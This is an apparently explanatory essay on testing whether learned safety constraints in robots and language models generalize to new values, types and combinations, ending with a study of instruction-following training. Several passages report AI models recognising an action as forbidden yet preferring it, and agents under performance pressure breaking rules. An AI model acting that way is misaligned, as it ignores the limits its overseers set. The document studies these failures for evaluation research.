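# How Learned Safety Constraints Generalize to New Cases, New Types and New Combinations

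## What a learned safety constraint is, and three ways to test it on something new

A safety constraint is a requirement that a system's behaviour must meet whatever its task. Engineers can program it directly, or they can let the system learn it from examples, from rewards and penalties, or from written rules. Learning saves them from spelling out every case in advance, but they then don't know how far the constraint will apply beyond the training data. People who build robots, reinforcement learning agents (programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward) and language models all face this problem. Their results are hard to compare, partly because "new" can mean several different things.

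Suppose developers teach a robot arm that clears tables two constraints in separate training sessions: do not touch mugs, and do not pass over a laptop. The robot then meets a mug of an unfamiliar shape, and an owner who wants ten centimetres of clearance instead of two. Both extend a rule the robot already has. A second owner wants it never to press on anything with more than five newtons of force, but neither existing rule covers force. Then somebody leaves a mug beside an open laptop, and the easiest way round the mug runs over the keyboard. Both rules are familiar here, but the robot has to obey them at the same time, which is the difficulty.

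In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a kitchen robot that follows a rule much like the laptop rule. It may carry a dry sponge over a laptop but not a cup of water. The software stores the rule as a pair, (laptop, above), then fits a geometric shape to the laptop's position and outline, stretched upwards to cover the space over it. The pair specifies the object and the kind of rule, and the fitted numbers specify where the rule applies.

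In general, a constraint is a type plus parameter values. A constraint type, or family, is a group of constraints that share one rule and differ only in those values. For example, "keep at least a given clearance from a named object" is a type. Its parameters are the object and the clearance, and "mugs, two centimetres" is one choice of values. The setting is everything outside the constraint, including the room, the task, the particular mug and the wording of an instruction. These terms let us define the three tests exactly and split the first into two.

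| Test | Type in training? | Values in training? | Setting in training? | Imposed together in training? | The table-clearing robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instance: new value | yes | no | yes | not at issue | ten centimetres from mugs, not two |
| New instance: new setting | yes | yes | no | not at issue | a mug of an unfamiliar shape |
| New type | no | no | yes | not at issue | a limit on contact force |
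| New combination | yes | yes | yes | no | mug and laptop rules in one episode |

In each row, only one thing differs from training, but real tests often change more than one. A test is zero-shot if the system gets no further training on the new constraint.

The definitions depend on what the developer counts as one type. Brunke and colleagues handle twelve spatial relations, including "above", "under" and "around", with the same kind of fitted shape. A developer could count these as twelve types, or as one type ("keep out of this region near that object") with the relation as a parameter. If they are one type, the mug rule and the laptop rule both belong to it, and a robot that handles "under" after training on "above" has handled only a new value, which is a much smaller achievement than handling a new type. So the developer has to list the types and decide which constraints to hold out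 of training before designing the test.

### Four forms of learned constraint

In reinforcement learning a constraint usually takes the form of a cost with a threshold. The framework is the constrained Markov decision process, in which every step in state $s$ with action $a$ yields a reward $R(s,a)$ for the task and, separately, a cost $C(s,a)$ for breaking the constraint. Training searches for a control policy $\pi$, the function by which the agent chooses its actions, that solves

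$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

Here $\gamma$, a number slightly below one, gives later steps less weight, and $d$ is the cost threshold, or budget. For the table robot, $C$ could be 1 at each contact with a mug and 0 otherwise. The constraint limits only the average over episodes, so a robot that bumps one mug in every twenty episodes satisfies a budget of 0.05.

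In the basic version, the agent learns a control policy for one cost and one budget, and the user supplies nothing about the constraint at test time. Changing the distance the agent must keep from a hazard requires more training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) lets the user state the constraint in a sentence. In its benchmark, HazardWorld, the sentence might tell the agent to stay more than two steps from water. A learned interpreter turns the sentence into a map of forbidden cells and a predicted budget, and a second learned network uses both to pick actions.

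Robotics more often starts from a failure set, the set of states that a constraint forbids. A function $h(s)$ marks it out: $h(s)$ is negative inside the set and positive outside. For the mug rule, $h$ is the distance from the arm to the nearest mug minus the required clearance. Staying out of the failure set takes foresight, because an arm that swings fast towards a mug five centimetres away has broken no rule yet and can no longer stop. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) describes such states as ones from which the robot is "doomed" to fail whatever it does. What remains when one takes them away is the maximal safe set, which *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines as all states from which some control policy can keep the robot out of the failure set indefinitely. A value function separates the two:

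$$V(s) = \min\Big\{h(s),\; \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows $s$ after action $a$. $V(s)$ is the closest the robot will come to failure if it does its best from now on, so a negative value means that failure is unavoidable.

A safety filter checks each action that the robot's ordinary control policy proposes and replaces any that would lead to the failure set. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained one filter for many constraints. When a proposed action scores too low, their filter samples a batch of alternatives and, from those that pass, uses the one closest to the original action.

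Such filters differ in what they learn and what the user supplies. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, 2025) deals with failures that are hard to express as a formula, such as spilling the contents of a bag. The robot learns the failure set from images, and the set is then fixed. In Tabbara and colleagues' filter, the user supplies a sentence ("avoid the milk box"), while the value function and the fallback actions are learned. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user supply a photograph of the unwanted outcome and a threshold for how near the robot may come to it. This filter adapts only to images of the kind used to train it to predict the scene. By contrast, Brunke and colleagues' filter has no safety training of its own. A language model proposes the unsafe pairs, and the filter is derived from geometry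 and equations.

Language models carry constraints in two further forms. A trained refusal is a tendency to decline certain requests, such as those for legal advice. Training stores this tendency in the model's weights, and at test time the model receives only the request, so there is no written rule to inspect or edit. A guard model is a second model that judges whether a conversation or an action breaks safety rules. Older guard models learn a fixed list of harms. Newer ones learn only how to apply a written policy, a document of rules supplied at test time. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill on 3,000 policies with up to 39 rules each, asking for the exact set of rules that a conversation violates.

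These differences limit what a developer can test. A system with no input for the constraint, like the plain reinforcement learning agent, can't be given a new clearance of ten centimetres, so a developer can do little more than put it in a new setting. The new-value and new-type tests need an input that can express the new requirement, such as a number, a sentence, a picture or a document. Trained refusals fall in between, since the usual question is whether the model will decline a kind of harmful request that its refusal training never covered and that no one has told it to decline.

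### Recognising a constraint and complying with it

If the table robot knocks over an enamel camping mug, it may not have recognised the object as a mug, or it may have recognised it but been unable to steer its arm around it. The first fault calls for more varied mugs in training and the second for better control, but counting broken mugs does not distinguish them. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of when tool-using language models should hold back, proposes the term "awareness failure" for when a system does not recognise a constraint and "compliance failure" for when it recognises the constraint but does not follow it. In that study the distinction is a hypothesis based on a close reading of 25 cases, but other work supports it more firmly.

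Just recognising which safety rules apply can be hard. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this step separately. The robot has a library of 93 written safety rules and must pick out the ones that apply to its task and scene. On 150 unfamiliar combinations of task and scene, the trained selector found 37.5 per cent of the applicable rules, compared with 24.3 per cent for a search by similarity of meaning. The selector picked exactly the right set in under 3 per cent of cases.

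The opposite measurement gives the system perfect recognition and counts the violations that remain. Tabbara and colleagues ran their filter once on camera images and a sentence, and once on the simulator's own record of where every object stood, with an explicit code for the objects to avoid. In a table-wiping task, the exact information cut collisions from 72 to 48 per cent of episodes. In a pick-and-place task, it made no difference. The collision rate was 46 per cent either way, compared with 76 per cent without a filter. Each figure rests on 50 scenes, so small differences mean little, but even with exact information, nearly half the pick-and-place episodes ended in a collision with an object whose identity and position the filter had been given.

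A language model can be asked whether an action is forbidden, and its answer can be compared with the action it prefers. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave three open-weight models the same workplace scenarios both as a question (allow this action or block it?) and as a choice of what to do next. In 60 scenarios where the action would work but the stated rules forbade it, Qwen3-32B judged the action forbidden and still preferred it in 16, Mistral-Small-3.2 in 35, and Gemma3-27B in all 60. The researchers then altered the models' internal activity in the direction that pushes the verdict towards "block". This moved the verdict strongly, but it shifted the preference for the forbidden action only 1 to 4 per cent as much as a direction derived from the action choice itself did. The study measured preferences among candidate actions, not actions carried out, but it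 is the clearest evidence here that a model can recognise that an action is forbidden and still fail to comply.

The size of this gap depends on the subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) finds that open-weight models correctly identify a harm and provide guidance for it anyway in 4 per cent of cases for trafficking and 79 per cent for surveillance. A developer who assumed that the trafficking rate also held for surveillance would greatly underestimate how often the models comply.

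Agents sometimes break a constraint because they can't finish the task without breaking it. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), agents under pressure to reach a performance target broke rules when no permitted route seemed open to them, and afterwards identified their own actions as unethical. If the mug and laptop are so close together that the robot has no free path, it can comply only by stopping, so a test that gives no credit for stopping doesn't measure compliance.

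Inferring the cause of a model's behaviour from the behaviour alone is risky, even when the cause looks obvious. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 said it would refuse burglary requests unconditionally, then advised a user who wanted to "snag a piece of my neighbor's yard". The audit counts this as the model breaking its own rule. But taking over a strip of lawn is not obviously burglary, and the model may never have linked the request to the rule.

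Good behaviour is also ambiguous, because an agent can comply with a constraint without having learned it. An agent may fail to send a forbidden payment only because the account is empty, and a robot that avoids every object will also avoid a forbidden mug. Testers can rule out these explanations by pairing each case with a nearly identical one in which the constraint does not apply, as with the cup of water and the dry sponge. Liu and colleagues built 263 such pairs and gave credit only when an agent got both cases right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models scored 59.5 per cent.

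### What a pooled score hides

Many evaluations group everything unlike the training data as "out-of-distribution" and report a single score. Suppose two table-clearing robots each face 100 trials of every kind. The first meets its constraints in 90 trials with new instances, 55 with new combinations and 5 with new types. The second meets them in 50 trials of each kind, so both score 50 per cent overall. The first robot is fit for a kitchen where only the crockery changes, but nearly useless to an owner with a new kind of rule. The second is not suitable for either. Doubling the number of new-instance trials would also raise the first robot's score to 60 per cent without any change to the robot.

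This happens with real systems. On SafePyramid, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have nearly the same average score, naming the exact set of violated rules in 34.9 and 35.0 per cent of cases. Zhang and colleagues also report results at three levels of difficulty. When each rule stands alone, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 58.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 scores 54.0. When rules contain exceptions and conditions that affect one another, GPT-5.5 scores 35.3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 30.4. When the rules are rewritten in an invented framework of unfamiliar concepts, both models fall, to 13.7 and 12.9 per cent. These levels do not match the three tests exactly, but a buyer whose written policy is full of exceptions would choose differently after seeing them.

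Some tests change several things at once, so breaking down the results afterwards cannot separate their effects. The main HazardWorld evaluation changes the maps, the wording of the constraints and the rewards together, and the agent keeps learning the new task while it is being scored. Violations could rise because the agent misread a sentence or because its control policy drifted as it learned from the new reward. Yang and colleagues partly separate these causes with a second run under the old reward. The sentences are new but express the same set of constraints as in training, so by the definitions above even the full test covers only new settings. Wu and colleagues' 37.5 per cent has a similar problem, since the rules in their test scenes may or may not have appeared in the training scenes, and the score does not separate familiar rules from new ones.

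Tabbara and colleagues are more careful. They claim transfer only to "unseen constraint instances within the evaluated constraint families", and state that their filter does not extend to new types. Even for new instances of known types, their results varied. In the pick-and-place task, the collision rate doubled from 26 to 52 per cent when the robot had to avoid an object the filter had never trained on. But when the block colours changed in a three-block stacking task, the robot still picked the blocks up in the right order about four times in five, as before.

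## Choosing which constraints to hold out

The designer has to decide which constraints to include in training and which to hold out before training starts, because anyone who decides after seeing the results can choose the split that makes the system look best. The designer first lists the constraint types, the values that each type's parameters can take, and the ways in which constraints may apply together. These lists form a grid of possible constraints. The designer assigns each cell to training or testing, then adds controls that rule out other explanations for a low score.

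Suppose the table-clearing robot has eight types of constraint: clearance from an object, no-go space above an object, speed, tilt of a cup, carrying height, load weight, contact force, and the temperature of any surface it puts things on. Each type has ten possible values, which gives 80 single constraints, and the eight types form 28 pairs. The designer holds out contact force and surface temperature altogether, along with three values from each of the other six types, such as clearances of four, seven and ten centimetres. The robot trains on ten of the 15 pairs that those six types form.

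| What the robot faces | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Single constraint, trained type, trained value | 42 | training |
| Single constraint, trained type, held-out value | 18 | new-value test |
| Single constraint, held-out type | 20 | new-type test |
| Pair of trained types, shown together | 10 | training |
| Pair of trained types, never shown together | 5 | new-combination test |
| Pair with one held-out type | 12 | reported apart |
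| Pair of the two held-out types | 1 | reported apart |

The last 13 pairs test a new type and a new combination at the same time. If the robot presses too hard on a plate while keeping clear of a mug, the cause could be the unfamiliar force limit or the need to obey two rules at once. These results therefore belong in neither the new-type score nor the new-combination score, but they are useful to an owner who plans to add a new rule to the old ones.

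The same mixing can occur in the five test pairs. Each pair of types has 100 pairs of values, and only 49 of them use two values from training. The other 51 include at least one new value, so the new-combination test should leave them out. The designer also sets aside some mugs, rooms and wordings for the new-setting test and uses familiar ones everywhere else.

Two held-out types give limited evidence, since one may happen to be easy. Four training runs, each holding out a different two of the eight types, would test every type as new once but require four times as much training.

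### Which pairs to train on

Holding out all five pairs that include clearance would be a bad choice, even though it gives the right split of ten pairs for training and five for testing. The robot would only have practised clearance on its own. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, show why this is a problem. They trained ordinary neural networks on synthetic tasks, each built by combining a few modules from a fixed set, and tested them on combinations absent from training. Large enough networks trained on enough data handled the new combinations well. They did worse when some module never appeared in training, or when one group of modules never appeared together with the rest. They also did worse when a few modules appeared very rarely, but not when a few appeared very often.

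For the robot, every type therefore needs at least one trained pair, and the trained pairs should link all six types together. With ten trained pairs, the second condition follows from the first, because six types split into two unlinked groups of at least two can form at most seven pairs. A designer who trains on seven pairs or fewer has to check that the types are linked. One good choice is to hold out a chain of five pairs: clearance with overhead space, overhead space with speed, speed with tilt, tilt with carrying height, and carrying height with load weight. Each type then keeps three or four trained pairs, and the mug beside the open laptop is a new combination.

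This way of splitting data comes from language research. Early tests held out long sentences, or sentences containing a word that training had shown only rarely. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, replaced these rules of thumb with a general method. They call the basic elements of an example atoms and the ways of putting them together compounds. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then face "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". A good split keeps the atoms as similar as possible in training and test while making the compounds as different as possible. To measure both, they use

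$$D_\alpha = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of item $k$ in the training set and $q_k$ its share in the test set. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Atom divergence uses $\alpha = 0.5$. Compound divergence uses $\alpha = 0.1$, which makes it matter more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often it does.

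For the robot, the atoms are constraint types and the compounds are pairs of types. Compound divergence is 1 because no pair appears in both training and test. Atom divergence is about 0.024 if we count only episodes with two constraints and show each pair equally often. It is above zero because clearance and load weight each make up a fifth of the constraints in the training pairs but only a tenth in the test pairs. Keysers and colleagues allow at most 0.02, and the designer can bring it below that by showing some training pairs more often than others.

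Keysers and colleagues applied the method to a set of 239,357 questions, which models had to translate into database queries. Three kinds of neural network scored above 95 per cent when the questions were split at random into training and test sets, but below 20 per cent when the split maximised compound divergence. Accuracy fell steadily as the divergence rose, and *-CFQ* (2020) reports the same pattern in networks designed to handle new combinations.

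Compound divergence is worth reporting as a description of a split, but a designer can't infer a test's difficulty from it without knowing what made the training and test sets differ. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) kept the test the same and added new verbs and sentence structures to the training set, and found that accuracy rose rather than fell as compound divergence increased. The additions raised the divergence by making the training set less like the test set, but they also gave the model more examples of different words and structures playing the same role. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) still finds that performance is correlated with a related measure of the distance between training and test combinations.

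### How wide a type should be

The experiments by Moisio and colleagues are also relevant to what counts as a new type. In one, small language models had to interpret sentences such as "The pizza in the oven burned" after training on sentences where phrases like "in the oven" came only after the verb. The models got 1.7 per cent right when the training set had few kinds of noun phrase. Accuracy rose to 69.3 per cent when the researchers added other kinds, such as phrases with adjectives and relative clauses, and to 92.4 per cent when they also added more verb tenses and two artificial kinds of phrase. None of the training sets contained the tested structure, and adding more sentences of the original kinds made no difference.

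When Moisio and colleagues gave new structures and new words about the same variety in training, accuracy rose with variety in much the same way for both, although earlier researchers had concluded that new structures are inherently harder for these models. How new a held-out item is therefore depends partly on how many related items are in training.

If types are defined too narrowly, such as one for each of the kitchen robot's twelve spatial relations, a held-out type is very similar to types in training, and the new-type test is too easy. Types can also be too broad. If every rule against physical damage belongs to one type, the robot's first force limit counts as only a new value, even though nothing in training taught it to measure or limit force.

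A workable rule is to put two constraints in the same type if a single check can decide both when given different names or numbers. A program that measures distance can check how close the robot is to a mug or a candle, but it can't measure force. Some cases will remain arguable. Even in grammar, where the categories have a long history, Moisio and colleagues note that one system attaches "on a mat" to "cat" and another attaches it to "a cat", which changes the number of structures in each category. When in doubt, the designer should hold out the wider group, because the results can always be divided more finely later, but a closely related constraint can't be removed from training the robot has already had.

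Some researchers doubt that a test of new structures is fair. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts argue in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (2025) that the large differences in performance between such tests reflect the tasks themselves. According to Moisio and colleagues, they also argue that the pizza test is not well posed. Moisio and colleagues reply that people readily understand sentence structures they have never met. For safety constraints, the objection holds only when nothing in training or in the robot's instructions mentions force. The robot then has no way to know that an owner cares about force, so failing the test is weak evidence about its ability to generalize. Stating the force limit at test time removes the objection.

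### Whether benchmark categories are separate types

Designers who work with language models often take their types from a benchmark's harm categories. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) checks whether such categories behave as separate dimensions. It uses results from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, for 81 models on 398 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts. HarmBench sorts its requests into seven categories of harm, such as cybercrime and harassment, and into three forms: direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

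Their method, item response theory, comes from educational and psychological testing. It estimates a difficulty for each request and an ability to refuse for each model, and uses them to predict which requests the model will refuse. If models differed only in a general tendency to refuse, one ability per model would be enough. Stewart and colleagues held out a fifth of the results and predicted them in several ways, measuring the error by log-loss. The best version with one ability per model had a log-loss of 0.322. Using separate abilities for the three forms of request reduced it to 0.258, and using one for each of the seven harm categories reduced it to 0.255.

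One dimension is therefore too few, but the seven harm categories predict barely better than the three forms. Most pairs of harm categories correlate at roughly 0.65 to 0.85, so models that do well on one tend to do well on the other. Copyright is the exception, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.64. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model has memorised, not on whether it judges the request harmful. After they removed copyright, separating direct from embedded requests still improved the predictions, but by less.

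Holding out harassment probably makes for an easier test than holding out copyright, even though the benchmark lists both as categories. Designers need to consider the form of the requests as carefully as their subject. If the trained categories contain mostly direct requests and the held-out category contains mostly embedded ones, a drop in refusals could come from the change in subject or the change in form.

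But these correlations are only a rough guide to transfer. They compare different models, so they don't show that training one model to refuse harassment makes it refuse anything else. Scores can correlate without any transfer, because a developer who trains against every category will produce a model that does well on all of them, and a careless developer will produce one that does badly on all of them. The sample also contains groups of related models, 21 of them from OpenAI, and two language models did the grading. Testing whether refusal spreads from one category to another requires leaving a category out of training.

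### Separating unfamiliar constraints from difficult ones

Even with a clean split, a low score on held-out constraints may only mean that those constraints are hard. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, includes an example of this problem. A model trained to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields does worse on photographs of North American ones. Part of the drop could come from denser planting, which makes the heads harder to pick out for any model, even one trained on North American fields.

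The remedy is to train a second model, called a ceiling model, on the test conditions as well, and then test it in the same way on fresh examples. In the wheat data, a model trained on both kinds of field scored 63.3 per cent on the test fields, and the ordinary model scored 49.6. The test fields are equally difficult for both models, so the 13.7-point difference is due to unfamiliarity.

For the table-clearing robot, the ceiling model trains on all eight types, all ten values and all 28 pairs, with the same total number of episodes as the ordinary model. Suppose the ordinary robot keeps its constraints in 80 per cent of trials with trained types and 50 per cent of trials with the held-out force limit, while the ceiling robot keeps them in 60 per cent of trials with the force limit. Then about 20 points of the 30-point drop come from difficulty and about 10 from unfamiliarity. This split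 may understate the effect of unfamiliarity, because the ceiling robot has more to learn from the same amount of practice and may do worse than a specialist could.

Sometimes the ceiling model does no better. *WILDS* describes models that predicted whether pedestrians stopped by New York police were carrying weapons. They performed much worse for some racial groups and locations, and training specifically on those groups didn't help. The suggested cause is noisier data, possibly because of biased policing. If a ceiling robot kept breaking the force limit, that would also suggest a problem other than lack of practice, perhaps a poor force sensor.

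The test scenes need matching too, because a scene with two constraints usually contains more objects and less free space than a scene with one. The fair comparison for a new pair is therefore a trained pair. In language tasks, differences in length can confound the comparison in a similar way. In the splits by Keysers and colleagues that maximised compound divergence, the training examples were shorter on average than the test examples. They found that length explained at most 22 per cent of the variation in accuracy, while compound divergence explained at least 81 per cent. But a split based only on answer length produced lower scores than its compound divergence would predict, so length did matter when it differed enough.

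The designer has to exclude pairs of constraints that contradict each other. If the robot may carry things no higher than 20 centimetres above the table and must also keep them 25 centimetres clear of it, no movement complies. The same two types are compatible when the clearance is 10 centimetres, so the designer has to check values as well as types, ideally by having a planner with full knowledge of the scene find at least one permitted route. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) uses a dictionary of conflicts for constraints on written answers. Redundant pairs are easier to overlook. A robot that stays two centimetres away from every mug can't press on one too hard, so adding a force limit for mugs wouldn't test anything further.

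The last control is how developers choose training settings such as the learning rate. Keysers and colleagues advise choosing them on a random split, because choosing them on data that resemble the test set leaks information about it. *WILDS* instead uses a separate validation set that differs from the training data in a similar way to the test set but isn't the same as the test set, and reports results as good or better. For the robot, that would mean holding out a third constraint type for tuning. In either case, developers don't use the force and temperature constraints until the final test.

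### What a language model has already read

The designer usually controls a language model's safety training but not its pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learns from a very large body of text. Leaving legal advice out of refusal training doesn't remove the web pages explaining that only a lawyer should give it. If the model then declines to advise on a lawsuit, it may be extending the refusals it learned in safety training or following a convention it picked up in pretraining. The problem is worse in tests that put the examples in the prompt instead of training on them, an approach that *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) describes as widely used for large models.

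*CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (Peng, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much such exposure matters for models that match images with captions. The benchmarks test whether a model attaches the right attribute to the right object. Peng and colleagues used COCO, a public set of captioned images, as a stand-in for the training data. In one benchmark, only 1.2 per cent of the samples contained no object-attribute pairing that also occurs in COCO. The pairings overlapped with COCO 79.8 per cent of the time in correct captions and 41.8 per cent in wrong ones, so a model could often choose correctly by preferring familiar pairings. When Peng and colleagues kept only the samples without this imbalance, the ranking of the models changed.

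Designers can try to avoid the problem by using invented words. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports that replacing the key words of a language test with words absent from pretraining made the scores of pretrained models drop sharply, while models without pretraining did as well as before. Exposure to the original words had probably inflated the pretrained models' scores. But unfamiliar words may also be harder to process, whatever the rule. Designers can measure that extra difficulty by rewriting some trained rules in the same way.

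In written policies, invented terms break the link between a rule and what the model has learned about it under its usual name. For example, a policy might forbid "veltering" and define it as telling someone how to proceed in a court case. The model has learned nothing about veltering, so it has to use the definition. But the definition describes legal advice in ordinary words, and the model has learned a lot about legal advice. If the designer also replaces those words, and then the words that explain them, eventually nothing connects the rule to the conversation it is supposed to govern. Rewriting can also lengthen the test. When Zhang and colleagues moved their policies in SafePyramid to an invented framework, the policies grew from 28.7 to 33.0 rules on average, and the input grew from 2,800 to 4,300 tokens (word fragments).

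Trained refusals have no written rule that the designer can rewrite, but the designer can test the model on the held-out type before and after safety training. If the model declines 40 per cent of requests for legal advice before and 70 per cent after, training on the other types has added 30 percentage points, provided the model hasn't also started declining harmless requests. That gain still depends on pretraining, because a model can't extend its refusals to legal advice without knowing what legal advice is. For language models, then, a "new type" can only mean one that was absent from safety training.

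## A study that runs all three tests on language models

Pyatkin and colleagues, whose dictionary of conflicting constraints is mentioned above, tested one family of language models on new values, new types and combinations of constraints. The constraints concern format and wording, such as a limit of ten sentences or a requirement to use a certain word three times. Although they don't concern safety, the study is a good example because a short program can check each constraint and the researchers varied values, types and combinations in separate experiments.

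### Templates, prompts and reward

The study starts from IFEval, an older benchmark with 25 constraint templates. Each template is a sentence with blanks, such as "at most N sentences", and corresponds to a constraint type. The number that fills the blank is the parameter value. By 2025 even some models with two billion parameters scored above 80 per cent on IFEval. To test whether models had learned a general skill or only those 25 templates, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 new templates for training, called IFTrain, and 58 for testing, called IFBench. One IFBench constraint requires two statements for every question, and another allows only words whose length is a prime number. The benchmark has 300 prompts, most of which add one or two constraints to a real user's request to a chatbot. Annotators checked that each constraint suited its request.

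For training, the researchers took requests from a public dataset and appended constraints from IFEval and IFTrain. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 such prompts. The model writes 16 replies to each prompt, programs score them, and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO makes the replies with above-average scores more likely. The reward for a reply to a prompt with $n$ constraints is

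$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i ,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the reply passes the check for constraint $i$ and 0 if it fails, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that set how much the constraint counts. If all constraints count equally, a reply that meets four out of five earns four fifths of the full reward. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the reply answers the request. The researchers call the method IF-RLVR, for instruction following through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

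Their main example is TÜLU-DPO, an open model with eight billion parameters that had already been through ordinary instruction training.

| Constraints tested | Templates in training? | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all | yes | 81.1 | 92.2 | 11.1 |
| IFEval, letter case | yes | 82.9 | 92.0 | 9.1 |
| IFEval, format | yes | 94.2 | 99.2 | 5.0 |
| IFEval, keywords | yes | 79.3 | 95.4 | 16.1 |
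| IFEval, length | yes | 68.6 | 89.3 | 20.7 |
| IFBench, all | no | 25.5 | 44.6 | 19.1 |
| IFBench, counting | no | 45.3 | 53.1 | 7.8 |
| IFBench, format | no | 35.2 | 64.3 | 29.1 |
| IFBench, words | no | 7.0 | 48.1 | 41.1 |
| IFBench, sentences | no | 13.3 | 36.7 | 23.4 |

The model gained more points on IFBench than on IFEval, but it also had more room to improve there. Training removed 59 per cent of its failures on IFEval and only 26 per cent on IFBench.

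### New values and a new setting

For the new-value test, Pyatkin and colleagues trained the model separately on three ranges of values and tested each version on IFEval. One range was the same as the test's, one included the test's range and extended beyond it, and one didn't overlap with it. In the last case, for example, a limit on the number of sentences might lie between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. Because the test never changed, its difficulty can't explain differences between the versions' results, and the version trained on the test's own range serves as a ceiling model.

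The model trained on separate values consistently scored lowest. Training on the wider range worked about as well as training on the test range, and often better. So developers who don't know which values users will ask for have good reason to train on a wide range.

But the low score could mean either that the model learned limits of 20 to 40 sentences and failed to extend them to shorter ones, or that it learned little from such loose limits. Many chatbot replies are shorter than 20 sentences even without a limit. If all 16 replies to a prompt meet a limit of 30, they all receive the same reward for meeting it, so the limit provides no training signal for GRPO. Training on tight limits and testing on loose ones would help separate the two explanations.

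The study also contains a new-setting test, although the researchers don't describe it that way. In the normal format, the user gives the request and the constraint together. In the rewriting format, the model has already answered, and the user asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint. On IFEval constraints, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another open model, scored 5 to 8 points lower on each format when it had been trained only on the other one. It scored 85.2 per cent on rewriting after training on the normal format, compared with 90.2 per cent after training on rewriting. On the normal format, it scored 81.5 per cent after training on rewriting and 89.1 per cent after training on the normal format. Training on a mixture of both recovered most of the loss. On IFBench constraints, however, the model trained on the normal format did slightly better at rewriting than the one trained on rewriting,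 scoring 71.7 per cent to the other's 68.6.

### New types

The rise from 25.5 to 44.6 per cent on IFBench is the study's main evidence that models can learn to follow new types of constraint. But by the single-check rule from the previous section, some of IFBench's 58 templates are hardly new. IFTrain and IFBench both include a template that requires a keyword as the m-th word of the n-th sentence. IFBench also requires ten palindromes where IFTrain requires one, and sets a maximum number of uses for words where IFTrain forbids using any word twice.

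These three IFBench templates are all in the "words" category, which has 13 templates and improved the most. If the templates occur equally often, the three near-copies could have added at most 23 of the 41 points, so at least 18 came from templates without such an obvious match in training. That is still a substantial gain, but a designer should remove near-copies before the test.

The IFBench results are also weaker evidence of overfitting than they seem. Before the new training, TÜLU-DPO scored 81.1 per cent on IFEval and 25.5 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues take gaps like this as a sign that most models overfit to IFEval's templates, but they deliberately chose challenging constraints for IFBench. Writing only in words of prime length, for example, is hard even with practice. The study has no ceiling model trained on the IFBench templates, so we can't tell how much of the 56-point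 gap comes from unfamiliarity and how much from difficulty.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a matched comparison. They trained models on all 29 IFTrain templates plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of the IFEval templates. For a model trained on only five IFEval templates, the other 20 are new types, and the model trained on all 25 serves as the ceiling. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, so unfamiliarity lowered scores. IFBench scores depended much less on the number of IFEval templates in training.

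A better score on trained types doesn't guarantee a better score on new ones. The researchers compared GRPO with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies, using the same prompts and starting model. GRPO scored 89.65 per cent on IFEval and DPO 79.67, but their IFBench scores were almost equal, at 30.6 and 29.3. After IF-RLVR, Llama 3.1, the base model from which TÜLU was built, scored lower than TÜLU-DPO on IFEval (88.2 against 92.2) but higher on IFBench (54.1 against 44.6). The base model learned to reason before replying and had five times as much room to write, so it may have had more chance to plan an awkward sentence.

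Pyatkin and colleagues left one IFEval category out of training at a time. This test is the closest to holding out a constraint type, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Leaving out length or keywords reduced the score most. Leaving out letter case or format made hardly any difference, and accuracy was still 89.65 per cent. This may not mean that models learn case and format rules from practice with other constraints.

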